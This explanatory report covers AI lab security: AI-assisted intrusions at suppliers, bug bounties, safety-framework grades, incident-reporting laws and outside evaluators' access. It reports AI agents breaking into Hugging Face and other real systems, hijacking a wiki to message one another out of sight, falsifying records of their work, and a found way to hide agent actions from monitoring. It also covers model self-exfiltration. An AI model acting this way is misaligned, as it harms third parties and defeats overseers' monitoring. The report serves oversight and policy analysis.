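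Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's findings at the Post's request. According to Infobae, he said that Cathedral had found "something big" and that Anthropic could have done much better. He also called connections to outside software a huge problem for any company. His view is more credible than either firm's description of itself, though he also works in the AI industry.

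### How much time AI saved

Pedhapati estimated that the OpenAI hack would have taken him two to three months alone without Claude, but three people using Claude did it in less than three days. That is at most nine person-days instead of 60 to 90, or about a seventh to a tenth of the work. The two to three months are only an expert's estimate of his own work, and the three days exclude Hacktron's earlier research into AI companies. Cathedral's 12 hours also exclude its failed attempts to break into Anthropic's own software.

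Hacktron used Claude Opus 4.8 to find the flaw in the forum's software but could not get the model to produce a working attack. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 that same night, and Hacktron got into users' accounts the next day. The team and the target had not changed, which suggests that the newer model helped, though the extra day of work may have helped too.

Tom's Hardware reports that Hacktron used a version of Claude with some restrictions relaxed for authorised security researchers, so an ordinary criminal might have received less help. But Infobae reports that Hacktron spent less than $3,000 on AI use, a cost that would have deterred few people.

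Defenders can also use AI to find flaws, but someone still has to fix them. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects and knew of fixes for only 629, or about 12%. Some reports may have been too recent for a fix, and Anthropic may not know of every fix. Even so, the gap is worrying for labs because suppliers build products from open-source components like the one in OpenAI's forum, and attackers can search the same code.

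### How close the intruders came to model weights

Infobae argues that every AI lab now works like two companies. One builds the model behind strong protection, while the other pays salaries and sells licences with the same tools as any other business. It says the recent intruders all came in through the business side and never got past the protection around the model-building side.

That view is mostly helpful, but it overstates how thoroughly the protection was tested. Hacktron reached a code repository belonging to the part of the lab that builds models, though OpenAI says it contains no weights. Neither firm is known to have tried to reach the weights, so the cases provide little evidence of how well either lab protects them.

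The cases show that a break-in to business systems can expose research discussions, whether on Slack, in meeting transcripts or in the work questions staff ask ChatGPT. A thief could use these messages to work out who has access to the model weights, but would still have to get past all the protections around the weights.

### Closing the routes

The table matches each link with a control. Its entries on Anthropic are less certain because the exact route is not public.

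| Link | Control | OpenAI's forum | Anthropic's business software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared sign-in | Separate identities for public sites and internal work | Would probably have protected employees' work accounts | Unclear |
| Session tokens and connected applications | Narrow permissions that expire | Would have limited what Hacktron could reach | Would probably have limited what Cathedral could reach |
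| Suppliers' software | Review before purchase and after major changes | Might have found the missing fix | Might have found the flaws |
| Connections between systems | Network separation | Little help against misuse of a valid login | Some help, depending on the route |
| Slow response to an intrusion | Alerts that trigger a block | Could have stopped unusual use of an account | Could have cut off access sooner |

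An OpenAI engineer with separate identities would use one account for the public forum and another for internal code. Someone who took over the forum account would find nothing useful connected to it. Separate accounts are easy to set up, but employees have to remember not to connect them later.

A lab can apply least privilege to connected applications by limiting what their tokens permit. If Codex can open only the folders an engineer is working on, a thief who takes over her account can't use Codex to reach the rest. The lab can also make each token valid for a single service, so a token stolen from the forum doesn't work in ChatGPT.

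A supplier review should establish how quickly a supplier installs security fixes and how much of the lab's data its product needs. Reviewers could easily miss a flaw like the one in OpenAI's forum, though, because it was in a component that Discourse had obtained from someone else. Although a lab's engineers can't fix a supplier's product, they can decide what it connects to. If a sales program can read only sales records, a flaw in it doesn't expose Slack. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs was therefore too pessimistic when he told TechRadar that a company's security is limited by its weakest supplier, whatever its own engineers do.

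Network separation allows only a few connections between a supplier's systems and the lab's own. In April 2026, Anthropic investigated a report of unauthorised access to its Mythos Preview model through a supplier's environment, possibly the same episode as the contractors' misuse of an access key. The company said it had no evidence that the problem had spread further, according to VPNCentral's *Unauthorized users reportedly accessed Anthropic’s restricted Mythos cyber model through vendor environment*. Separation may have protected Anthropic's other systems, but not the model, which people could already use from the supplier's side. Separation also does little when two online services exchange data through an approved connection, as many business software products do.

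Anthropic said its monitoring had flagged some of Cathedral's activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access "the same day". It also switched off the affected services until the suppliers confirmed they had fixed the flaws. The response was sensible, but same-day action may be too slow against agents that need less than 12 hours to finish. If an alert goes off after two hours and a person responds eight hours later, the agents may be nearly done.

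An automatic block would save those eight hours but would sometimes interrupt honest staff. Suppose a lab has 200 connected applications and each sets off a false alarm once every 100 days. The lab would then have two false alarms a day. If someone can check and restore a connection in 15 minutes, handling them would take half an hour a day. This is a small burden if the block suspends only the suspicious connection, but if it shut down all of Slack, staff would soon want to turn it off.

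### Higher rewards for finding flaws

On 2 November 2026, OpenAI announced larger bug bounties. The midpoints of its reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws rose more than fourfold on average, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026). A critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT or Codex can now earn a base payment of up to $30,000. Exceptional findings could already earn up to $100,000, and new bonuses can bring the total to about $172,000.

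OpenAI gives the example of a flaw that lets someone take over a ChatGPT account with one click. The payment would rise from $6,500 to $51,577 including bonuses, according to Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT*. Hacktron had received the same $6,500 for a flaw that gave it access to employees' accounts. OpenAI will top up bounties awarded in the 30 days before the announcement, but it paid Hacktron too early to qualify, on 1 September.

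The new bonuses include an extra 15% for a reproducible demonstration of a flaw. That should help OpenAI's engineers sort real problems from a growing number of unreliable reports. The open-source project curl ended its bounty programme in January 2026 after receiving too many such reports, some of them written with AI. But paying more for proof may encourage testers to go further into a system than they need, so the rules have to state clearly where testers must stop.

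Labs also pay for reports of problems with their models' behaviour. In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a separate bounty programme for safety and abuse risks that don't count as security vulnerabilities. Anthropic has an invitation-only programme for jailbreaks that work across many kinds of request.

Higher rewards reduce supplier risk less if the rules exclude suppliers' systems, as OpenAI's did for the forum. A June 2026 version of Anthropic's rules offered a discretionary $100 for flaws that third parties had to fix. Labs have good reason to be careful, since they can't give outsiders permission to attack another company's servers. But testers motivated by money will tend to look elsewhere, even though both Hacktron and Cathedral got in through suppliers' software. A lab's contracts could require important suppliers to allow testing, and the lab could then pay as much for flaws in their systems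 as for flaws in its own.

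## Audits, incident reports and legal duties

A bug bounty only finds the flaws that outsiders happen to look for. If nobody claims a reward for six months, the lab may be secure, or the testers may have stopped looking. An audit is more systematic because someone inside or outside the company checks whether its stated controls exist and work. Lawmakers in the EU, California, New York and Illinois now require large AI developers to describe their security and report some incidents, and Illinois will also require an outside audit every year.

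### Four checks and what they establish

To certify a company's procedures, an assessor compares its written rules with a standard and checks records to see whether staff follow them. The assessor can establish that the rules exist and that staff followed them in the cases examined, but not that the rules would stop a thief.

In a test attack, hired testers try to break in. If they succeed, they have proved that a route exists. A failed attempt is harder to interpret, because the result depends on the testers' skill, the time they had and what their contract put off limits. A foreign agency with a hundred people and a year could still succeed where three testers failed in two weeks.

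A review of logs can uncover intrusions that nobody noticed at the time, as Anthropic's search of 141,006 test runs did, but only if the systems recorded the relevant events and someone reads enough of the records. Six of those runs had entered real systems. A reviewer who read a random sample of 1,000 runs would have had about a 4% chance of finding at least one of the six, and would have had to read roughly 15,000 for a 50% chance.

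Testers can also assess a model's behaviour by giving it tasks and recording what it does. The results are evidence about model safety, but they don't show whether an employee could steal the weights. Similarly, a certificate for good password rules doesn't show whether the model would attack someone else's server.

A company can pass a certification and still fail a test attack. One hypothetical lab requires managers to review each quarter who can open the repository containing its training recipe, and to close the accounts of departing staff within a day. The assessor reads the last four reviews, checks the accounts of 25 former staff and finds that the lab closed them all on time, so the lab earns its certificate.

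A month later, testers start with an ordinary employee's login and search old chat messages. They find an access key that an engineer made for an automatic backup program, and the key still opens the repository. It appeared in neither the quarterly reviews nor the list of leavers because the program was not an employee. Every record the assessor saw was accurate, but the rules did not cover programs' keys. The lab can add these keys to the quarterly review so that the next assessor can check them.

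### Grading the labs' promises

Outsiders rarely get to carry out these checks, so they often rely on what companies publish. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks, which are policies for managing catastrophic risks from their models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the twelve frameworks that had been published by then. The graders worked at SaferAI, which assesses how AI companies manage risk.

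They used 65 criteria, adapted partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, in four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process. They scored each company from 0% to 100% on each criterion, according to how fully its framework addressed it. One researcher scored the first three areas and another scored governance, then two more checked that the scoring was consistent across companies.

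The companies scored poorly, with a median of 18%. Anthropic had the highest overall score at 34%, just ahead of OpenAI at 33%, and Cohere had the lowest at 8%. A company that copied the best provision from each of its peers would have scored 54%, so companies could close much of the gap without inventing new measures.

Two parts of the evaluation correspond roughly to operational security and model safety. "Containment" covers measures to prevent theft of a model, including by the model itself, and "deployment" covers safeguards against misuse. Amazon scored highest on containment, with 74%. Its framework has nearly three pages on security and names the encryption standards the company uses. Microsoft scored 49%, Anthropic and OpenAI 40% each, Meta 10%, and xAI and Naver 0%. Deployment scores were closer together, with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind at 40% and the others between 10%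 and 30%.

There was much less evidence that the measures would be good enough. Amazon got 50% for using mathematical methods to verify some of its containment measures, but eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on this criterion. No company scored above 25% for deployment measures.

#### Why vague promises scored badly

xAI's framework stated that the company had "implemented appropriate information security standards". Nobody outside xAI could show that it had broken this promise, because xAI decides what is appropriate. Stelling and colleagues also gave less credit for "we may consider" than for "we will", since a company that only promised to consider something can do nothing and still keep its word.

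A promise without numbers could still score well if it was specific. G42, a company based in Abu Dhabi, received 90% for describing in words which thieves its security should stop at each level of model capability. OpenAI received 10% on the same criterion because it did not state what level of security would be enough. No company scored above 10% on measurable targets for its safeguards, such as a rule that fewer than 1% of jailbreak attempts may succeed.

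Such a target would be easier to check, but it would need a fixed test, because a lab could otherwise meet a 1% limit by trying only weak jailbreaks.

#### What a published document can't show

A framework shows what a company has promised, but not what it does. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they may underrate a company that has strong internal practices but discloses little about them, and overrate one that makes detailed promises and breaks them. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without an accompanying report on test results, although it had committed in its framework to sharing them.

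The graders also checked only whether a framework described a process, not how good the process was. A company could score well for promising outside audits and then hire an auditor who knew little about AI. Some scores depended on the graders' judgement. Meta scored one point higher than Google DeepMind, while another rating project, AI Lab Watch, gave DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, mostly because it assessed more than the frameworks.

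SaferAI had helped write G42's framework, which it then ranked third overall. SaferAI disclosed this, and G42's text may simply be clearer, but taking advice from the graders gave G42 an obvious advantage. Security is also hard to grade this way, because a lab may have good reason to keep its defences private. Amazon gained marks for publishing details that another careful company might withhold.

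The scores are also partly out of date, because Anthropic's are based on its May 2025 policy, which it rewrote in February 2026. The frameworks deal with catastrophic risks, so a good score is little evidence of how well a company prevents ordinary leaks. The company with the highest score, for example, published its own source code by mistake in March 2026.

### The European code

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act legally requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to assess and reduce that risk. They must also report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. The Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out how to do this in more detail. Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the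 Act.

The Code's main provision on insiders, quoted in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), requires signatories to protect against insider threats, including "(self-)exfiltration or sabotage carried out by models". This wording covers a model that copies its own weights as well as an employee who copies them, and it looks far-sighted after OpenAI's agents took over one of the company's internal services. Signatories must also give the AI Office "a description of all security mitigations implemented".

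According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), the Code also requires companies to assign responsibility for four jobs: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the work, and providing assurance. Companies must give the people in those jobs enough money, staff, information and computing power. Clear responsibility matters in cases like the alert of June 2026, after which OpenAI decided that it needed written rules on who may halt a test.

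A signatory to the Code must first report a serious incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), the company must then send updates every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The reports cover the sequence of events, the harm, the model's involvement and the root cause. The first report on a serious cybersecurity breach, which under the Code includes the copying of model weights, is due within five days.

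#### The first requests for information

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026 and used them within weeks to question some of the most advanced developers about safety and security, and more than 30 companies about copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the security questions were mainly about how labs prevent people or AI from stealing a model, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (2026). The Commission also asked how much access labs give to outside evaluators and how they monitor a model once the public can use it.

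Sources give different dates for the AI Office's first requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Euractiv reported on the requests on 26 August, so at least the first ones must have gone out before 29 August.

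The Commission has not named the companies that received the security questions, and receiving a request does not imply wrongdoing. But the Commission can fine a company for giving misleading answers, and it can later evaluate a model itself. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its annual turnover for breaking the Act's rules. These powers could make the requests more useful than published frameworks, and a lab can also give officials details of its defences that would help thieves if published.

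#### Does the Act cover a model still in testing?

Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that OpenAI probably did not have to report the attack on Hugging Face under the EU AI Act, because Article 2(8) exempts testing before a model goes on the market. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, which supports his reading. But the European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* points out that some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale in Europe. It is hard to see why a developer's duties for a product should lapse whenever the developer tests it. OpenAI notified the EU under the Act anyway, according to Euractiv, so nobody has had to decide whether the exemption applied.

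OpenAI has also filed a report on an episode in the spring, when its agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to message one another. Article 55 requires such reports "without undue delay". According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, a Commission spokesperson confirmed the filing but would not say when it arrived, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI met that requirement.

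### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 calculations. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a framework and comply with it. Among other things, the framework must describe the company's "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer" by insiders or outsiders. The law's text appears in AGORA, a database of AI laws, as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

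"Unreleased" could mean only the weights of models that are not yet on sale, or all weights that the developer hasn't published. The broader reading makes more sense, because a thief who copies the weights of a model on sale gets something just as secret.

Delaney and colleagues note that SB 53 sets no minimum level of security. According to Stelling and colleagues, a company can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but it remains unclear what counts as a violation. A lab that falls short of a strong promise therefore faces more legal risk than one that keeps a weak promise, which gives company lawyers a reason to prefer the vague wording that scored so badly. The law does make it harder for a company to weaken its commitments quietly, because a company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

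New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, and much of it matches California's law. California requires companies to describe how they "approach" each subject, while New York requires them to describe "in detail" how they handle it, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*. This small difference may make companies' descriptions less vague. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and failing to report an incident counts as a violation, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*.

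#### Illinois' annual audit

In 2026 Illinois enacted SB 315, which requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Neither California nor New York has such a rule. The auditor examines whether the company complies with the act and whether its internal compliance controls work. The duty begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer if that is later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

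The auditor must have technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. These rules remove the most obvious conflicts of interest, though an auditor may still go easy on a client it hopes to keep. The company must publish a "high-level summary" within 30 days of receiving the report, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

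A more serious weakness is that the audit mostly concerns compliance. If a framework promises only "appropriate" security, an auditor will struggle to find a violation. Like the hypothetical lab's certificate, the audit could then be accurate without showing whether a thief could get in. An auditor who also commissioned a test attack would learn much more. SB 315 might require such a test, depending on how people interpret its instruction to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices".

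Such standards hardly exist yet for AI security. The specialists whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked audit protocols for AI companies seventh among the field's most important priorities, and specifications for top-level test attacks second among the most cost-effective. Some of the contributors sell such services, but the shortage of standards is real. Illinois has given the industry until 2028 to agree on what a competent audit involves.

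#### The White House accord

A voluntary agreement could bring outside auditors in sooner. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). No court can enforce the accord, so a company that ignored it would risk embarrassment, but skipping the Illinois audit would break the law. The accord's main advantage is that it commits competitors to the same steps at the same time.

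### Three leaks and the duty to report

Under California's law, a developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or exfiltration, counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury". The other kinds of incident are harm from a catastrophic risk, a loss of control that causes death or injury, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer.

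*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives New York's deadline as 72 hours, with reports going to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Carahsoft's *IL AI Safety Measures Act* gives the same deadline for Illinois, where developers report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Delaney and colleagues describe the New York and California texts as substantially identical, and Skadden notes that the Illinois law generally follows both, so the condition about death or injury probably applies in all three states.

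None of these rules would have required a report about the leaked draft announcement of Claude Mythos, because nobody got any model weights and nobody was hurt. Personal details in the other exposed files might have raised separate questions under privacy law.

The American laws give the same result for the leak of Claude Code's source, because source code isn't weights. Under the European Code, one could argue that a leak this large was a serious cybersecurity breach, though the provision seems to be meant for attacks and stolen weights rather than a packaging error.

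The laws differ most on copied weights. Suppose a thief copies a frontier model in January and the lab discovers the theft in March. In June the thief uses the model to attack a hospital, injuring patients. The lab learns in August that the stolen model was used in the attack.

Under the European Code, the lab has to report the theft within five days of discovering it in March. In California, the duty to report begins in August, and the lab then has 15 days. New York's 72-hour deadline would also start in August. If the thief never hurts anyone, or nobody ever traces the harm back to him, neither state's deadline starts.

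| Event | California | New York and Illinois | European Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked draft announcement | No report | No report | No report |
| Leaked product code | No report | No report | Probably no report |
| Copied weights, no known injury | No report | Probably no report | AI Office, within 5 days |
| Copied weights that lead to an injury | Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days; another authority within 24 hours if there is imminent danger | State authorities, within 72 hours | AI Office, within 5 days of discovering the theft |

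A foreign intelligence service could therefore steal a lab's model weights without the lab owing California an incident report. This is hard to reconcile with the law's purpose. AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* explains that governments need early warning so that they can step in before an incident becomes a catastrophe, but a report that is due only after someone is hurt comes late. Large developers do send California a summary of the risks from their internal use of their models, normally every three months, but this is no substitute for a report of a theft.

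According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, an earlier version of the act listed "unauthorized access to the model weights" and the critical failure of technical or organisational controls among reportable incidents. Lawmakers dropped this broader rule, and the final text is closer to California's.

Confirmed copying of frontier weights should be very rare, so a state could require companies to report it without also requiring reports of minor problems such as lost passwords. There is a case for a high threshold for minor problems, because companies deal with them constantly and an office that received a report on each would have trouble spotting the important ones. A high threshold also suited California's lawmakers, who wanted to regulate lightly.

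A lawyer could argue either way about whether the attack on Hugging Face, one of the most serious AI security incidents so far, meets the threshold. The harm came from a model rather than a thief. California's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks by a model without meaningful human oversight, but only if they could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Nothing on that scale seems to have happened. The clause on deception might apply, since some agents falsified records of their work, but it covers only deception that undermines the developer's controls and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. It also excludes behaviour that a test was designed to produce.

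### Should reports be public?

California law exempts incident reports from the state's public records act, and officials must consider trade secrets and cybersecurity before sharing a report with anyone else. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish a yearly summary of the reports that leaves out names.

The best reason for confidentiality is that an account of a security failure can help the next attacker. A report that explains how someone got in also describes a weakness that the lab may need weeks to fix and that other labs may share. Delaney and colleagues recommend that labs put information about insider threats in a confidential annex because a malicious employee could use it as a guide.

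Confidentiality may also produce franker reports, because a company that fears headlines and lawsuits will let its lawyers trim what it says. The Commission tries to reduce this fear by not treating a report as an admission of wrongdoing, though act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* cautions that this principle may not hold in practice. Early reporting matters partly because logs expire and systems overwrite their records, so a company that spends a month deciding whether to report may have less evidence to report.

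Nearly everything outsiders know about the Hugging Face attack came from OpenAI, the company that caused it. The DIGITAL SME Alliance complains about this, and those who favour public reports begin their argument with it. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked OpenAI for "radical transparency" and wanted it to release the details so that others could study them, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. Hugging Face had set an example by announcing the break-in before it knew who was responsible.

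The events that followed are good evidence for his side. OpenAI's public announcement prompted Anthropic to run the search that found break-ins by its own models. If OpenAI had sent only a confidential report to a regulator, Anthropic might have started looking much later, or not at all. A regulator could have passed on a warning without naming OpenAI, but with so few frontier labs, everyone would have guessed. For the same reason, California's yearly summary has to be vague to keep companies anonymous. It may also reach other labs many months after they needed it.

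Much of the disagreement goes away if the regulator and the public get their reports at different times. A lab can warn anyone in danger at once, tell a regulator within days, and publish an account after it has closed the route. OpenAI published its technical report about five weeks after its first announcement, so this schedule seems realistic. The lab could still leave passwords, names and flaws that other companies have not fixed out of the public account, as long as the regulator sees the full version and can object if the lab has cut too much.

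## Secrecy and outside scrutiny

A regulator can only ask a lab about a danger that somebody has noticed, and secrecy reduces the number of people who can notice one. Suppose a lab changes a model's design so that the model does more of its reasoning without writing it down. Under strict compartmentalisation, the lab tells only the 40 people who work on the design, and not the staff who read the model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. Those staff find fewer warning signs and report that the model behaves better, although they may just be seeing less of its reasoning.

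Outsiders know even less than that monitoring team. They usually learn of a danger because the lab gives them access or an employee tells them, and a lab worried about spies has reason to restrict both access and what employees say.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI says the three mishandled sensitive information. The researchers say the company punished them for speaking up about safety or for working with outside researchers.

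Before joining OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a 2025 paper arguing that companies should preserve people's ability to read a model's written reasoning. In the summer of 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal story carried by Mint, some people in the industry discussed models that would write down less of their reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood Research's chief scientist, wrote a draft urging companies not to adopt such designs. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar draft. Balesni says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He says that after OpenAI authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt, he also gave Greenblatt a version without company secrets.

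Greenblatt was also one of the three outsiders who studied the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI's offices, and Korbak was the company's main technical contact for that investigation. Korbak says he talked to Greenblatt on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but its thinking less visible. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the reporting "confused". Within weeks the company was investigating a leak. Its security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. The investigators saw that some of the researchers had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete automatically. A week later OpenAI called the three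 into simultaneous meetings and dismissed them. Greenblatt denies giving The Information anything confidential.

#### What each side says

OpenAI, which fired three safety researchers, says its investigation found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", as quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The company says the breach of trust went beyond what the researchers described in their public letter, and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

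OpenAI does not identify the information in any of these statements or accuse any of the three of being The Information's source. Press accounts differ on what the information was. The Journal reports that the company suspected a leak about the internal designs of its models. The Australian magazine Information Age, citing the BBC, reports that some of the information was an analysis of OpenAI's models by an "external organisation".

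All three researchers say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside the company and never received a written explanation for their firing. Korbak says OpenAI told him only that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, and he replied that "talking to METR was my job", as quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni says OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. In their letter, the researchers say Balesni removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

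Wang says OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. By her account, she had asked the company to remove that access nearly a year earlier, but it had not done so. She says that in September she opened a sensitive message to the executive by mistake, reported it immediately and told nobody else what it contained. OpenAI's spokeswoman told the Journal that the company did not have a problem with the access itself. OpenAI may have objected to something Wang did with the access, which would contradict her account, or it may have had another reason altogether. The public record doesn't show which. If Wang is right about her request, though, OpenAI left a security weakness open for months after an employee pointed it out.

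The accounts are partly compatible. A researcher could use an unapproved app without revealing a secret on it, and a company could enforce a genuine rule more strictly against people who had annoyed its managers. Disappearing messages, which Korbak calls a "basic security best practice", protect a conversation from someone who later steals the phone, but they also delete evidence that might have supported either side.

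#### The effect on colleagues

Korbak says former colleagues told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. This is second-hand evidence from someone with a stake in the dispute, but the effect is plausible even if OpenAI had good grounds for all three dismissals. The company has a fair reason to keep personnel matters private, but employees who don't know what their colleagues did wrong can't tell which conversations are safe, so a cautious person will avoid all of them.

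OpenAI had already dismissed two researchers over alleged leaks in 2024: Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had warned the board about Chinese spying, and his colleague Pavel Izmailov. Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported that it was unclear what information they had allegedly leaked. Wang says the three were "not the first" to leave OpenAI in suspicious circumstances. The earlier case doesn't help decide who is right in this one.

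### What evaluators may see and publish

If staff are afraid to talk to outsiders, formal agreements with outside evaluators matter more. Under these agreements, a lab gives an organisation such as METR access to some of its systems and negotiates what the evaluator may publish.

The older arrangements gave labs a lot of control. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post before publication. METR disclosed this at the top of the post.

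In a pilot from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI to examine its system for monitoring AI agents. The two researchers could read internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI's staff accompanied them, and they used company devices that never left the building. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the evaluators found a way for agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, though the evaluators had not verified this.

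OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which the company could redact sensitive information. METR and Redwood had agreed to these terms, which also barred them from independently disclosing what OpenAI redacted. Readers therefore can't judge whether the missing parts would change their conclusions.

The Hugging Face investigation that same summer had better terms in this respect. METR could state that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where its post noted otherwise. OpenAI told Reuters that evaluators can normally disclose whether it has made major redactions, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. The pilot seems not to have met that standard.

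Anthropic announced a broader arrangement on 15 October. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes giving a METR team "employee-like access". The company says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can instead examine the evidence privately and publish their reasoned conclusions.

Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same systems access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture (the design of a model's network). Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may publicly dispute these redactions without revealing the redacted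 material.

These terms apply only to METR. Anthropic plans three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval to publish. Reuters also reported that as late as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions.

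In November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, on terms that vary. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes Transluce's six weeks of access as "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI may decline requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what it got. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

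| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI's summer pilot with METR and Redwood | OpenAI and Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Six METR employees | One researcher from each organisation | Staff approved by OpenAI |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, without architecture | Internal code, documents and some staff, with an escort | Selected models, internal tests and transcripts |
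| What they may publish | Their findings, with narrow redactions | A broad summary, with redactions | Findings on released models, with redactions |
| What they may say about redactions | They can dispute them publicly | They could not disclose them independently | They can say if restrictions meaningfully affected their conclusions |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's agreements but argues that they do not fulfil Sam Altman's September pledge to match Anthropic's commitment. Transluce's description of its access supports his argument. OpenAI calls this a first phase, so it could still fulfil the pledge.

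### Must architecture stay secret from evaluators?

Anthropic lets METR see a great deal but not model architecture, which it says has a high risk of leaking. The argument for this exception starts from the claim that architecture is valuable and easy to carry. That claim is sound, because someone can memorize the details and share them elsewhere even if their company-issued laptop never leaves the building.

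The argument also depends on the assumption that telling evaluators makes a leak much more likely. Suppose 150 employees know a design and each has a 0.2% chance of leaking it in a given year. The chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.998^150, or about 26%. Six equally careful evaluators would add less than one percentage point. If each evaluator were five times as likely to leak as an employee, the six would add about four points. If a leak shortens a lab's lead by six months, as assumed earlier, those four points would reduce the expected lead by about eight days. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why evaluators add little risk when many employees already know the secret. If only ten people knew it, six equally careful evaluators would raise the chance of a leak from 2% to about 3%, which is a much larger proportional increase but still a small absolute one.

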